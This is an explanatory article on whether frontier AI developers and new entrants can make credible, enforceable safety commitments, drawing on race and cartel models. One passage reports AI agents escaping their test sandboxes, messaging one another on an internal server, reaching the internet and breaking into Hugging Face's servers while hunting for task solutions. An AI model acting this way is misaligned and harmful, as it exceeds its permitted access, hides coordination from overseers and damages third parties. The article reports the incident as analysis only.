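# Enforceable safety agreements between frontier AI developers and new entrants

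## Who would be bound, and what they would promise

Frontier AI developers train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. At the end of 2026, they are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of others, most of them American. Their newest models write software, carry out research tasks and work as agents, pursuing a goal over many steps on a computer with little human direction. The heads of several of these companies now say that capabilities are growing too fast for safety work to keep up, and that they would slow down or accept stricter safeguards if their rivals did the same. A safety agreement would be a way to meet that condition. Each party would promise to give up some speed, capability or sales for the sake of safety in return for the same promise from the others.

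An agreement among today's frontier developers would leave out companies that are not at the frontier yet. A newcomer is a developer that reaches the frontier, or tries to, after those developers have signed. No binding agreement exists yet, so any example of a newcomer has to be a company that would count as one if the leaders signed tomorrow.

### Four kinds of newcomer

Some newcomers are start-ups founded by people who have left a frontier laboratory, and they begin with the expertise of a frontier developer but not the revenue. For example, Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, and its chief scientist, John Schulman, co-founded OpenAI.

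A large company that enters late is in nearly the opposite position. Microsoft had data centres, customers and cash long before it had a leading model. It sold OpenAI's models for years before it began releasing large general-purpose models of its own in 2025. Microsoft is a borderline case of a new entrant, since some observers already count it among the top laboratories.

Foreign developers are another group, meaning those based outside the country whose government backs the agreement. Mistral AI, which is based in Paris, would be a foreign developer under an American agreement.

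Finally, a developer can build on a model that someone else has released openly. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who downloads them can train the model further without paying for the most expensive stage. Nous Research, an American start-up, made its Hermes 4 model in 2025 by further training Meta's Llama 3.1. Hermes 4 was not a frontier model, but anyone could use the same method with a stronger open model.

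These kinds overlap, and some newcomers have already made safety pledges. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that had published a policy on severe risks by December 2025. The twelve include Microsoft and several smaller or non-American developers, among them Magic, Cohere, South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Thinking Machines, Mistral and Nous Research are not on the list.

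### Four kinds of promise

The least demanding promise is to report training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Reporting rules normally apply only above a set amount of training compute, called a compute threshold. For example, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

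Pre-release testing is a more demanding commitment. The developer, or an outside party it gives access to, tests the model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. OpenAI, for example, runs its models through ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that involve breaking into software, to work out which safeguards they need before deployment.

An if-then commitment is a promise to have stated safeguards in place once a model reaches a stated capability. OpenAI's policy, for example, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. That level covers capabilities that would create an unprecedented kind of severe threat. The lower "High" level covers capabilities that significantly worsen existing threats. At that level, the company must have security controls during development but needs safeguards against misuse only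 by deployment. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Most of these policies are voluntary, though California's Senate Bill 53 now requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with such a framework.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. For example, on 30 November Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next flagship model, the long and costly first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller internal research runs continue during the delay, and that the company says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. It has promised nothing beyond that, and Diario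 TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents the delay and related measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

The four promises burden a company at very different times. Reporting a number takes almost no effort. Testing takes staff and perhaps some weeks before each release. An if-then commitment requires nothing on the day a company signs it, but may become very burdensome later, when the company has a powerful new model and most wants to use it. Pacing is a burden from the first day, and the burden is greatest when a rival does not pace. A newcomer that is not yet established will therefore find some of these promises far easier to make than others.

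### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym with weaker safeguards than its products have. The models ran inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep their actions away from the outside world. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on those tasks found ways around the isolation, left messages for one another on an internal software server, reached the internet and began to look for solutions on other companies' systems. Between 10 and 12 July they got into Hugging Face's servers, using previously unknown software flaws and passwords that users had left exposed. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation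 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved in the unsanctioned exchange of messages. Most of them already had the answer they needed, but kept going because they reasoned, wrongly, that the scoring program would also check how they had found it.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. Its staff linked the alarm to the intrusion the next day, and the company disclosed the link publicly on 21 July.

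No one was hurt, and OpenAI says that the events did not affect its customers' data. But a promise to test models before release would not have covered the model behind most of the attack, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the attack itself took place during a test. One OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant. If a developer can miss this internally, an outsider who relies on its reports will miss it too. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to investigate. But it limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

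OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and predicted that many models from other developers, including open models, will soon have comparable capabilities. OpenAI is an interested party, and its post offers no measurements to support the prediction. If it is roughly right, an agreement limited to today's leading developers would cover the most dangerous models for only a short time.

Within days, employees of the laboratories took up the matter in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement published on 28 July. It had 1,171 signatures at an early count and 1,324 when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it. The signers argue that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US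 government to support international work on the technical means and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". The signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

The letter does not call for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signers want the ability to slow AI development but disagree about the rest. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would still be better than panic in a crisis. The signers also include people at potential new entrants, such as Schulman of Thinking Machines and, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*, employees of Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. All of them signed as individuals,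 and their signatures do not commit their companies to anything.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was by then saying something similar. He told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Then, on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI said in a joint appeal that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and urged the laboratories to begin working together (New York State Assembly, 2026).

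The most detailed proposal came on 12 September from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. Two things changed his mind. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he believes has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the world's internet-connected machinery. Others in the field would dispute this forecast, but it explains his haste. He thinks a delay of even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to work on safety.

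His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's, the means to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei concedes that parts of this are legally difficult and need government support, since antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves.
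3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified.

Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in this order. But they depend on one another, because limits on progress mean little unless someone can check whether a company is observing them, which is the evaluators' job.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace. A few days later, Huamani and Chan (2026) observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of these companies could in theory slow down, but competition keeps each from doing so alone, so the proposals rest on mutual collaboration and, to some extent, regulation. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. By the beginning of December,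 there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

By then Amodei had concluded that voluntary steps would not be enough. In a second essay, on 30 November, he called for a federal law, arguing that a single company that does not comply could endanger the public. His proposed law would apply to frontier companies and exempt smaller ones. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, replied that the plan was "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. His objection was that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs and start-ups cannot. The exemption answers part of this complaint, but it also means that a newcomer would have no obligations until it crossed whatever threshold the law set, and would then face the full cost just as it began to compete with the leaders.

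### Believing, checking and enforcing

People tend to conflate credibility, verification and enforcement when they call a commitment "real" or "serious." A commitment is credible if others can rely on it, either because keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest when the time comes or because breaking it will be impossible. If neither holds, there is a commitment problem, in which everyone would gain from the promise but each would later have reason to break it, so nobody relies on it. Verification means that someone other than the promiser can check whether the promise is being kept. Enforcement means penalizing a party that breaks its word.

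A contract might set a ruinous fine for secret training runs and still be worthless if nobody can detect them. This autumn, by contrast, OpenAI made a pledge that outsiders could check but not enforce. On 12 September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, who it says receive access to internal resources "based on what each evaluation needs" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the pledge. OpenAI describes them as a first phase, so it may yet close the gap. Because the pledge and the announced terms were both public, Mowshowitz could compare them within two weeks, but his finding did not oblige OpenAI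 to do anything.

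## When a promise to hold back can be believed

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, if he would support a pause that all his rivals were certain to join. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement." In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination should be hard when both sides say they want it.

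Even a sincere promise to hold back faces a commitment problem, because whoever makes it may later want to break it. A chief executive may sincerely intend in the spring to hold back a model, then find in the autumn that a rival is about to release one and that investors are losing patience. Rivals can foresee this, so the chief executive's intention does not persuade them to slow down. The chief executive can foresee their reaction too, and so has less reason to slow down in the first place.

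In game theory, cheap talk is a message that does not directly change anyone's payoffs. It can still help people coordinate. If two drivers meet on a narrow road and signal that they will keep left, both will do so because neither gains by swerving. Cheap talk fails when the speaker would gain by winning the other side's trust and then breaking it. A credible commitment works even then, because it removes the gain from cheating or makes cheating impossible.

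AI developers could be in either situation. Fudenberg and Koh argue that when the danger is small relative to the profit from further progress, a firm wants to continue whatever its rival does. When the danger is large, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops, so they only have to coordinate. Difficulty in making credible commitments can also keep AI agents from deals that would benefit all of them, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

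### An illustration from cartel theory

Economists have long studied a similar promise among the members of a cartel, who agree to restrict their output to keep prices high. Each member could earn more for a while by secretly selling more. No court will enforce the agreement, so it lasts only if every member expects to lose more by cheating than it gains.

The same reasoning gives a simple, illustrative calculation for AI developers. Suppose n equal developers have agreed to hold back and share a prize of 1 in every period, so each receives 1/n. A developer that breaks the agreement gets the whole prize for the k periods before the others detect it, and nothing after that. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of profit a period from now. At δ = 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today.

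Keeping the promise for ever is worth (1/n) / (1 − δ). Breaking it is worth (1 − δ^k) / (1 − δ). The promise holds if keeping it is worth at least as much as breaking it, which simplifies to:

δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n

| Developers | δ^k must be at least | Longest detection time at δ = 0.9 | Longest detection time at δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 6 periods | 13 periods |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3 periods | 7 periods |
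| 4 | 0.75 | 2 periods | 5 periods |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 period | 2 periods |

If a period is three months and δ is 0.9, two developers can rely on each other even if they take a year and a half to notice cheating, but four developers have to notice within six months. With eleven, the promise fails even if they notice after one period. Each added developer makes everyone's share smaller, while the reward for cheating stays the same. Patience makes the promise easier to keep, because a developer that cares more about later profits has more to lose by cheating.

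The calculation assumes that cheating is always detected and that the penalty is total, but a developer that has secretly trained a stronger model still has the model after its rivals find out. It also assumes that the developers are equals, though in reality unequal stakes make some of them more tempted to cheat than others. Its largest omission is the risk that a race between AI developers causes a disaster that ruins the cheat along with everyone else, whereas the breakdown of a cartel lowers its members' earnings and their customers' prices. This risk gives each developer a reason for restraint that no cartel member has, and the formal models of AI races differ mainly in how they treat that reason.

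### A race in which nobody can promise anything

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the oldest of these models, includes no agreements. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016, and later work still builds on it.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

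Every team loses from a disaster, yet the teams still skimp on safety. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own. If no team knows how capable anyone is, each chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if the result exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams (n) or the enmity between them (e) rises. It increases with μ, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping.

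The paper's most surprising result is that the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about their own and one another's capabilities. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the paper's formulas give a risk of 0% if no team knows any capability, including its own, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if every team knows everyone's. With five teams, the corresponding figures are 60%, 67% and 67%.

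A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the leading team cuts safety whenever its lead over the runner-up is narrow, however capable both of them are. In this model, the safest case is always the one where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When enmity and μ are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

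The information in this model is about who is ahead, not who is keeping a promise, so the result is not an argument against inspecting developers. The teams choose their level of safety once and nobody can respond, so nothing would make a promise credible. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way out of the race but do not model them. Their result does suggest that an inspector who checks compliance should avoid revealing which developer is ahead, since the inspector may learn this too and letting the others know could make matters worse.

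### Promises with a penalty attached

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who can make promises and punish those who break them. Two developers race for a large prize over about 100 rounds. Working safely costs money and takes longer. Working unsafely is free and faster, but it risks a disaster that would wipe out the risk-taker's gains. The model uses evolutionary game theory, so developers in a population of 100 tend to copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating their best move.

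Without promises, the outcome depends on the probability of disaster. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, developers collectively do best by racing when that probability is below 33%, and they do race. Above 78%, they do best by working safely, and safe work prevails. Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if they all worked safely, but the population drifts towards racing.

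Han and colleagues then add a stage before the race in which each developer can offer to work safely. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. If one breaks it, either the partner or an outside institution slows the offender down. A partner that punishes also loses some speed. Nobody punishes a developer that openly declined to commit.

In the riskier part of the dilemma, developers work safely without needing a commitment. In the less risky part, the most successful developers commit, work safely with anyone who does the same, punish those who cheat, and race against anyone who refuses to commit. Because they race against those who refuse, a developer gains nothing by staying out and hoping that the others will be careful anyway. When the risk is low, openly refusing to commit is the most successful strategy. According to the paper, this is a benefit, since punishing all risky work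 would suppress innovation that is worth the risk. The scheme works less well when punishing slows the punisher as much as the offender, and some developers then commit and cheat.

This shows that a voluntary promise can hold if a penalty comes with it. But in the model, partners see unsafe work as soon as a round is over, and someone has the power to slow the offender down. A real agreement would struggle to provide either condition, though Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could ensure compliance. The disaster in their model also destroys only the gains of the developer that took the risk, and they measure only the developers' welfare. A one-in-three chance of disaster can count as acceptable on those terms, but it would not if the disaster harmed the public.

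### Restraint when the danger is shared

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each improve their technology at a fixed speed until they stop. A firm that stops cannot start again. As long as either firm continues, a disaster can happen that would end both firms' profits, whichever is ahead. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

If stopping is irreversible and each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither has to promise anything, because the act of stopping is itself believable. At some point the technology becomes so dangerous that a firm would not want to go further even if its rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and, with no one left to race, will want to stop too. So neither firm goes past that point, although both go at least as far as a monopolist would.

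Now suppose that news of a stop takes time to arrive. Meanwhile, the firm that stopped is losing ground, and it is still in danger because its rival has not stopped. If the news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain, though equilibria in which both stop exist as well. In the simplest version of the model, stopping first is worthwhile as long as the average delay is shorter than:

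(λ − α + β) / (rα)

Here λ is the risk of disaster per unit of time while the race continues, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them, and r is the firm's discount rate. Greater danger makes the firms more tolerant of delays in receiving news, because continuing to race is worth less to them. Impatience makes them less tolerant of such delays.

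Real developers can resume training whenever they like, so it is a strong assumption that a stop is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop this assumption two months later in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, each of two firms can choose any speed from zero to a maximum of 1 and change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at its own constant speed g, which is below 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that limit, the danger grows the further ahead the firm gets, and a pause doesn't end it until safety knowledge catches up. Pacing here means advancing as fast as safety knowledge does.

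A firm that paces gives up speed of 1 − g. If it does so alone, its profits grow more slowly by (1 − g)α. If both firms do so, each loses less, only (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival has slowed down as well. These two amounts divide the possible levels of danger into three ranges:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the danger is too small to justify even a joint slowdown. Racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
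- Between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm will pace if it expects the other to do so, and race if it expects a race.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not, since a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half the maximum speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at nine-tenths of the maximum, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, apart from anything it does to make models safer, because firms give up less speed by keeping pace with it.

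An agreement would matter most in the middle range. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival draws level. If the rival keeps racing regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing at once. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race. The leader slows down if it expects the rival to pace once they are level.

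A threat can sustain such a bargain. Both firms pace as long as both always have, but if either one races, both race forever after. The threat is credible because, in this range, racing is the best reply to a racing rival. Pacing can then last exactly when each firm prefers pacing together to racing together. The logic is the same as in the cartel calculation, except that the penalty is now a return to a race that endangers everyone, including the firms that impose it.

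### Competition for the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) is more pessimistic about voluntary promises. Gan models three laboratories during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety and decides once what share to devote to making models more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the potential gains of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one laboratory wins a commercial prize, and arriving a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds against that rival by 2.5.

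Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a laboratory accepted it. Under a common rule that binds all three laboratories, slowing further is worthwhile as long as another month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which offsets the loss from waiting. A laboratory in a race would need a reduction of about 8.3 points. Of this, 0.25 again offsets the loss from waiting, 0.5 arises because each laboratory takes account of only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

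Laboratories that race get through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the probability falls to 6%. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again.

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the strength of competition so that the laboratories choose to race at that speed. The paper therefore shows how strong competition would have to be for companies to race despite a 75% risk, not that they would do so. The common rule leaves only 0.06% of computing power for capability research, partly because the laboratories in the model earn nothing from customers along the way and so lose little by waiting. If the rule is allowed to delay the end of the takeoff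 by at most a year, the probability of catastrophe is 47%.

The conclusion about pledges depends on another simplification, that each laboratory chooses its speed once and keeps to it. This means no laboratory can threaten to race if another breaks its word. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, that threat sustains pacing in the middle range. Gan's result is best read as applying to pledges that a laboratory can break without the others responding.

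In Gan's model, agreements that cover safety work but not speed leave most of the risk in place. If every laboratory has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, all of them move the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only from 75% to 53.6%. If they also coordinate their pace, it falls to 4.1%. By this reasoning, the accord that companies signed at the White House in September would not slow the race, since it provides for audits but sets no limit on speed.

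### What rivals cannot see

Companies mostly learn about one another's models at release, and the strongest models may be in internal use for months before then. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* includes a version where each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of (1 − g) times the lag's length. If a firm that chooses safety advances at half the maximum speed (g = 0.5), six months of secret racing produce a lead worth three months of work at full speed. The rival can start racing when it finds out, but it cannot take away that lead. In the cartel calculation, by contrast, a cheating firm keeps no advantage after detection.

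Pacing fails at any lag when the danger is low and works at any lag when the danger is high enough. In between, it works only up to a maximum lag, which is sensitive to the danger. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, the values in one of the paper's examples, the formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.09 units of time for a constant hazard of 0.6 and about 0.61 for a hazard of 0.9. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through embedded evaluators.

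This version assumes that hidden models bring neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys them. That looks too optimistic after the events of July, because the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was an internal one. If hidden models are dangerous too, secret racing is less attractive to the racer, but it also endangers rivals before they have anything to respond to.

More openness can sometimes do harm, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. If this suspicion is strong, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium, even if both would have been willing to stop. If trust is high, firms are willing to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, neither will stop first, but they can still stop together on an agreed date. Faster news can undermine this agreement because a firm then loses little by continuing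 past the date until it sees the other stop, and if both do this, neither stops.

In an example from the paper, each firm gives its rival about an 8% chance of being willing to stop at all. A joint stop is possible if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. It is impossible if the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, and becomes possible again below 0.56, where stopping first is worthwhile. An 8% chance is enough only because the danger is extreme: if the race continues, disaster arrives after one unit of time on average. The precise numbers mean little, but the example shows that a modest improvement in monitoring could undo an agreement that a large improvement would secure.

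Gan considers complete openness, in which every laboratory immediately publishes its findings about capabilities. No laboratory can then get ahead, so they stop racing and all slow to the common pace. Gan notes that in practice publication takes time, laboratories would keep some research private, and foreign rivals would also read the findings.

These results are compatible with the earlier finding that knowing rivals' capabilities increases the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that learns a rival is close behind can respond only by cutting its own safety. In the later models, a firm can use what it learns to hold back when its rival does, or to punish cheating. Information about rivals therefore helps when firms can use it to maintain an agreement.

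### Whether more danger brings more restraint

It seems natural that companies would be more careful with a more dangerous technology. Most of the models bear this out, but not all.

| Model | What greater danger does | Whether holding back removes the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Makes safe work prevail above a certain level | Yes, for the developer that works safely |
| *Racing to Ruin*, main version | Makes firms stop earlier | Yes, once both have stopped |
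| *Racing to Ruin*, lasting danger | Can make firms race for longer | No, it stays at the level reached |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Makes pacing easier to sustain | Yes, once safety catches up |

The exception is a variant that Fudenberg and Koh sketch at the end of *Racing to Ruin*, in which a dangerous technology stays dangerous after everyone stops improving it. A firm that stops still faces the existing danger and avoids only the increase that further progress would bring. It stops when the proportional gain in profit from a little more progress is no greater than λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the danger already present and λ′ is how fast it grows with further progress. If r is 0.1 and λ′ is 0.02, a firm facing a danger of 0.1 stops when the gain falls to 10%. A firm facing a danger of 0.3 continues until the gain falls to 5%, because its future is less valuable and it has less reason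 to protect it.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the danger also persists during a pause, but greater danger favours restraint. This is because safety research eventually catches up, so waiting ends the danger. If the firms are already too far beyond what safety research can handle, however, the wait is too long to be worthwhile and they race. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to, since danger encourages restraint when holding back can still remove the danger, but may discourage it when it is too late for that. This supports making an agreement early, before models get too far ahead of safety research.

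### When self-interest is enough

One reply to the commitment problem is that if racing would probably destroy the company that races, holding back is in its own interest and needs no enforcement. Fudenberg and Koh show that this reasoning is sound under certain demanding conditions.

A company's promise to hold back can be believed only if a disaster would harm the company itself. In both papers, a disaster permanently ends every firm's profits. Most accidents don't have that effect. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked another company. A company can rationally accept considerable danger if others will bear most of the harm. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took society's losses into account.

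Companies also have to believe in the danger. In these models, firms know exactly how great the danger is and agree about it, but real developers do neither, and many would reject a forecast as alarming as Amodei's. A company that thinks a disaster very unlikely will behave as if the danger were in the low range, where no threat of renewed racing can make pacing worthwhile. If there are only two firms, one such company is enough to restart the race. If it is wrong about the danger, it will find out too late to help its more cautious rival.

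Even if both conditions hold, shared danger may make restraint possible without guaranteeing it. Throughout the middle range, two firms that expect a race will have one, although both would prefer to pace. This is the only range where non-binding public statements, like those of Hassabis, Amodei and Altman, might help, because the outcome depends on what each company expects of the others, and the statements could change those expectations. The models do not include such statements, so this is a plausible extension of them and not a result.

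Finally, the number of companies matters. Fudenberg and Koh's models have two firms, although their argument for stopping when all firms can see one another extends to more. In Gan's calibration, the probability of catastrophe from racing rises from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four, because each laboratory takes account of a smaller part of the hazard it adds and has more rivals to take the prize from. Those figures assume that the total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory adds its own hazard, competition does not necessarily make each one go faster, but the total risk still rises in every case that Gan calculates.

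## Why newcomers may be unable to promise restraint

Most of these models treat an additional developer as a copy of the ones already there. A real newcomer starts with fewer customers, a shorter record and a weaker model than the leaders, and these differences could make its promises harder to believe. The argument that newcomers cannot credibly promise restraint has five premises:

1. Others can rely on a promise only if breaking it would cost the promiser more than it gains.
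2. A newcomer has little revenue or reputation to lose.
3. A newcomer can catch up only by moving faster than the leaders, so a rule that slows everyone equally keeps it behind.
4. Companies that do not exist yet cannot sign anything.
5. When the leaders hold back, entering the race becomes more rewarding.

If all five hold, an agreement among the leaders attracts developers that cannot credibly join it. Leaders who foresee this have less reason to sign.

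### Rising states and rising companies

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided peacefully. One of his answers is that a state growing stronger can offer generous terms today but cannot commit to keeping them, because it will later be able to demand more and no higher authority will hold it to the deal. A declining state that foresees this may attack while it still has the advantage, even if both states would prefer a lasting bargain.

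In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that bargaining breaks down when power shifts quickly and the shift is large compared with what the two sides save by avoiding war.

For example, suppose two states divide a territory that yields 1 a year. At a discount factor of 0.9, its income from this year on is worth 10 today. A war would destroy a fifth of that and leave 8 for the winner. The rising state has a 20% chance of winning a war today, so the declining state can expect 6.4 from attacking now. To prevent this, the rising state offers to take nothing this year. But from next year, it can insist on at least what it could expect from a war then. If its chance of winning rises to 60% by then, that claim is worth 4.32 today. The declining state would keep at most 5.68, so it attacks. If the chance rises only to 40%, the declining state could keep up to 7.12, and peace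 is possible.

Among AI developers, the newcomer is the rising side. The leaders cannot attack it, but they can keep it from catching up by refusing to slow down. A newcomer might sign almost anything while its models are weak, because the terms would restrict it very little. The leaders need to know how it will behave two years later, and its signature is weak evidence of that.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI systems that may one day escape human enforcement. It concludes that a commitment is most likely to work if humans secure it while they still have leverage. For companies, this suggests binding a newcomer early, while it still needs outside money and equipment. A start-up is also easier to bind than an AI system that can outwit whoever enforces the agreement.

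The comparison with war is weaker for two American companies because, unlike Fearon's states, they have a court above them. If the law allowed and enforced safety agreements, a newcomer could bind its future self as it does when it signs a ten-year lease. Its difficulty in promising restraint would therefore come from the lack of an enforceable agreement, not from being new. The comparison is closer for developers in rival countries.

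### Promises that rest on conviction

Some people keep their word even when they lose by it, so expected gains and losses aren't the only things that can make a promise believable. Some newcomers exist because their founders thought the established companies were careless. Former OpenAI employees, for example, founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. A founder who fears a catastrophe may hold back even when it would be more profitable not to.

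Rivals, however, have to distinguish such a founder from one who professes caution only because it appeals to employees and customers. Both will make the same speeches, so rivals can tell them apart only by actions that an insincere founder would be unwilling to take, such as turning down revenue or giving an outsider the power to block a release.

An agreement also has to bind a company, and the company may not keep its founders' convictions. Founders leave, boards replace them, and a company that needs more funding has to satisfy investors who may not share the founders' fears. A promise of caution is therefore some evidence of how a newcomer will behave in its first years, but weaker evidence of what it will do once it has a leading model to sell.

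### What a newcomer has to lose

A company that has kept expensive promises for years would waste that record by breaking one. A start-up has no such record, and it may have few customers to lose. Some newcomers have more at stake. Customers or regulators could punish Microsoft's other businesses, for example, for what it did in AI. Even a start-up without revenue may have a high valuation, which would collapse if investors thought it had ruined its prospects.

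Even for a company that has little to lose, the temptation depends on how much it could gain. The earlier calculation for equal developers assumed that each could seize the whole prize by cheating. For unequal developers, let s be the share of the prize that a developer receives under the agreement, and g the share it could seize by breaking it. The discount factor δ and the detection time k are as before, and a cheat still earns nothing once the others notice. The developer keeps its promise if:

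1 − δ^k ≤ s/g

The left side is the share of all future value that falls in the k periods before detection. At δ = 0.9, the first period accounts for 10% of that value and the first six for 47%.

| Developer | s | g | Longest detection time at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer level with the leaders | 0.05 | 1 | Fails even at 1 period |
| Newcomer slightly behind | 0.05 | 0.25 | 2 periods |
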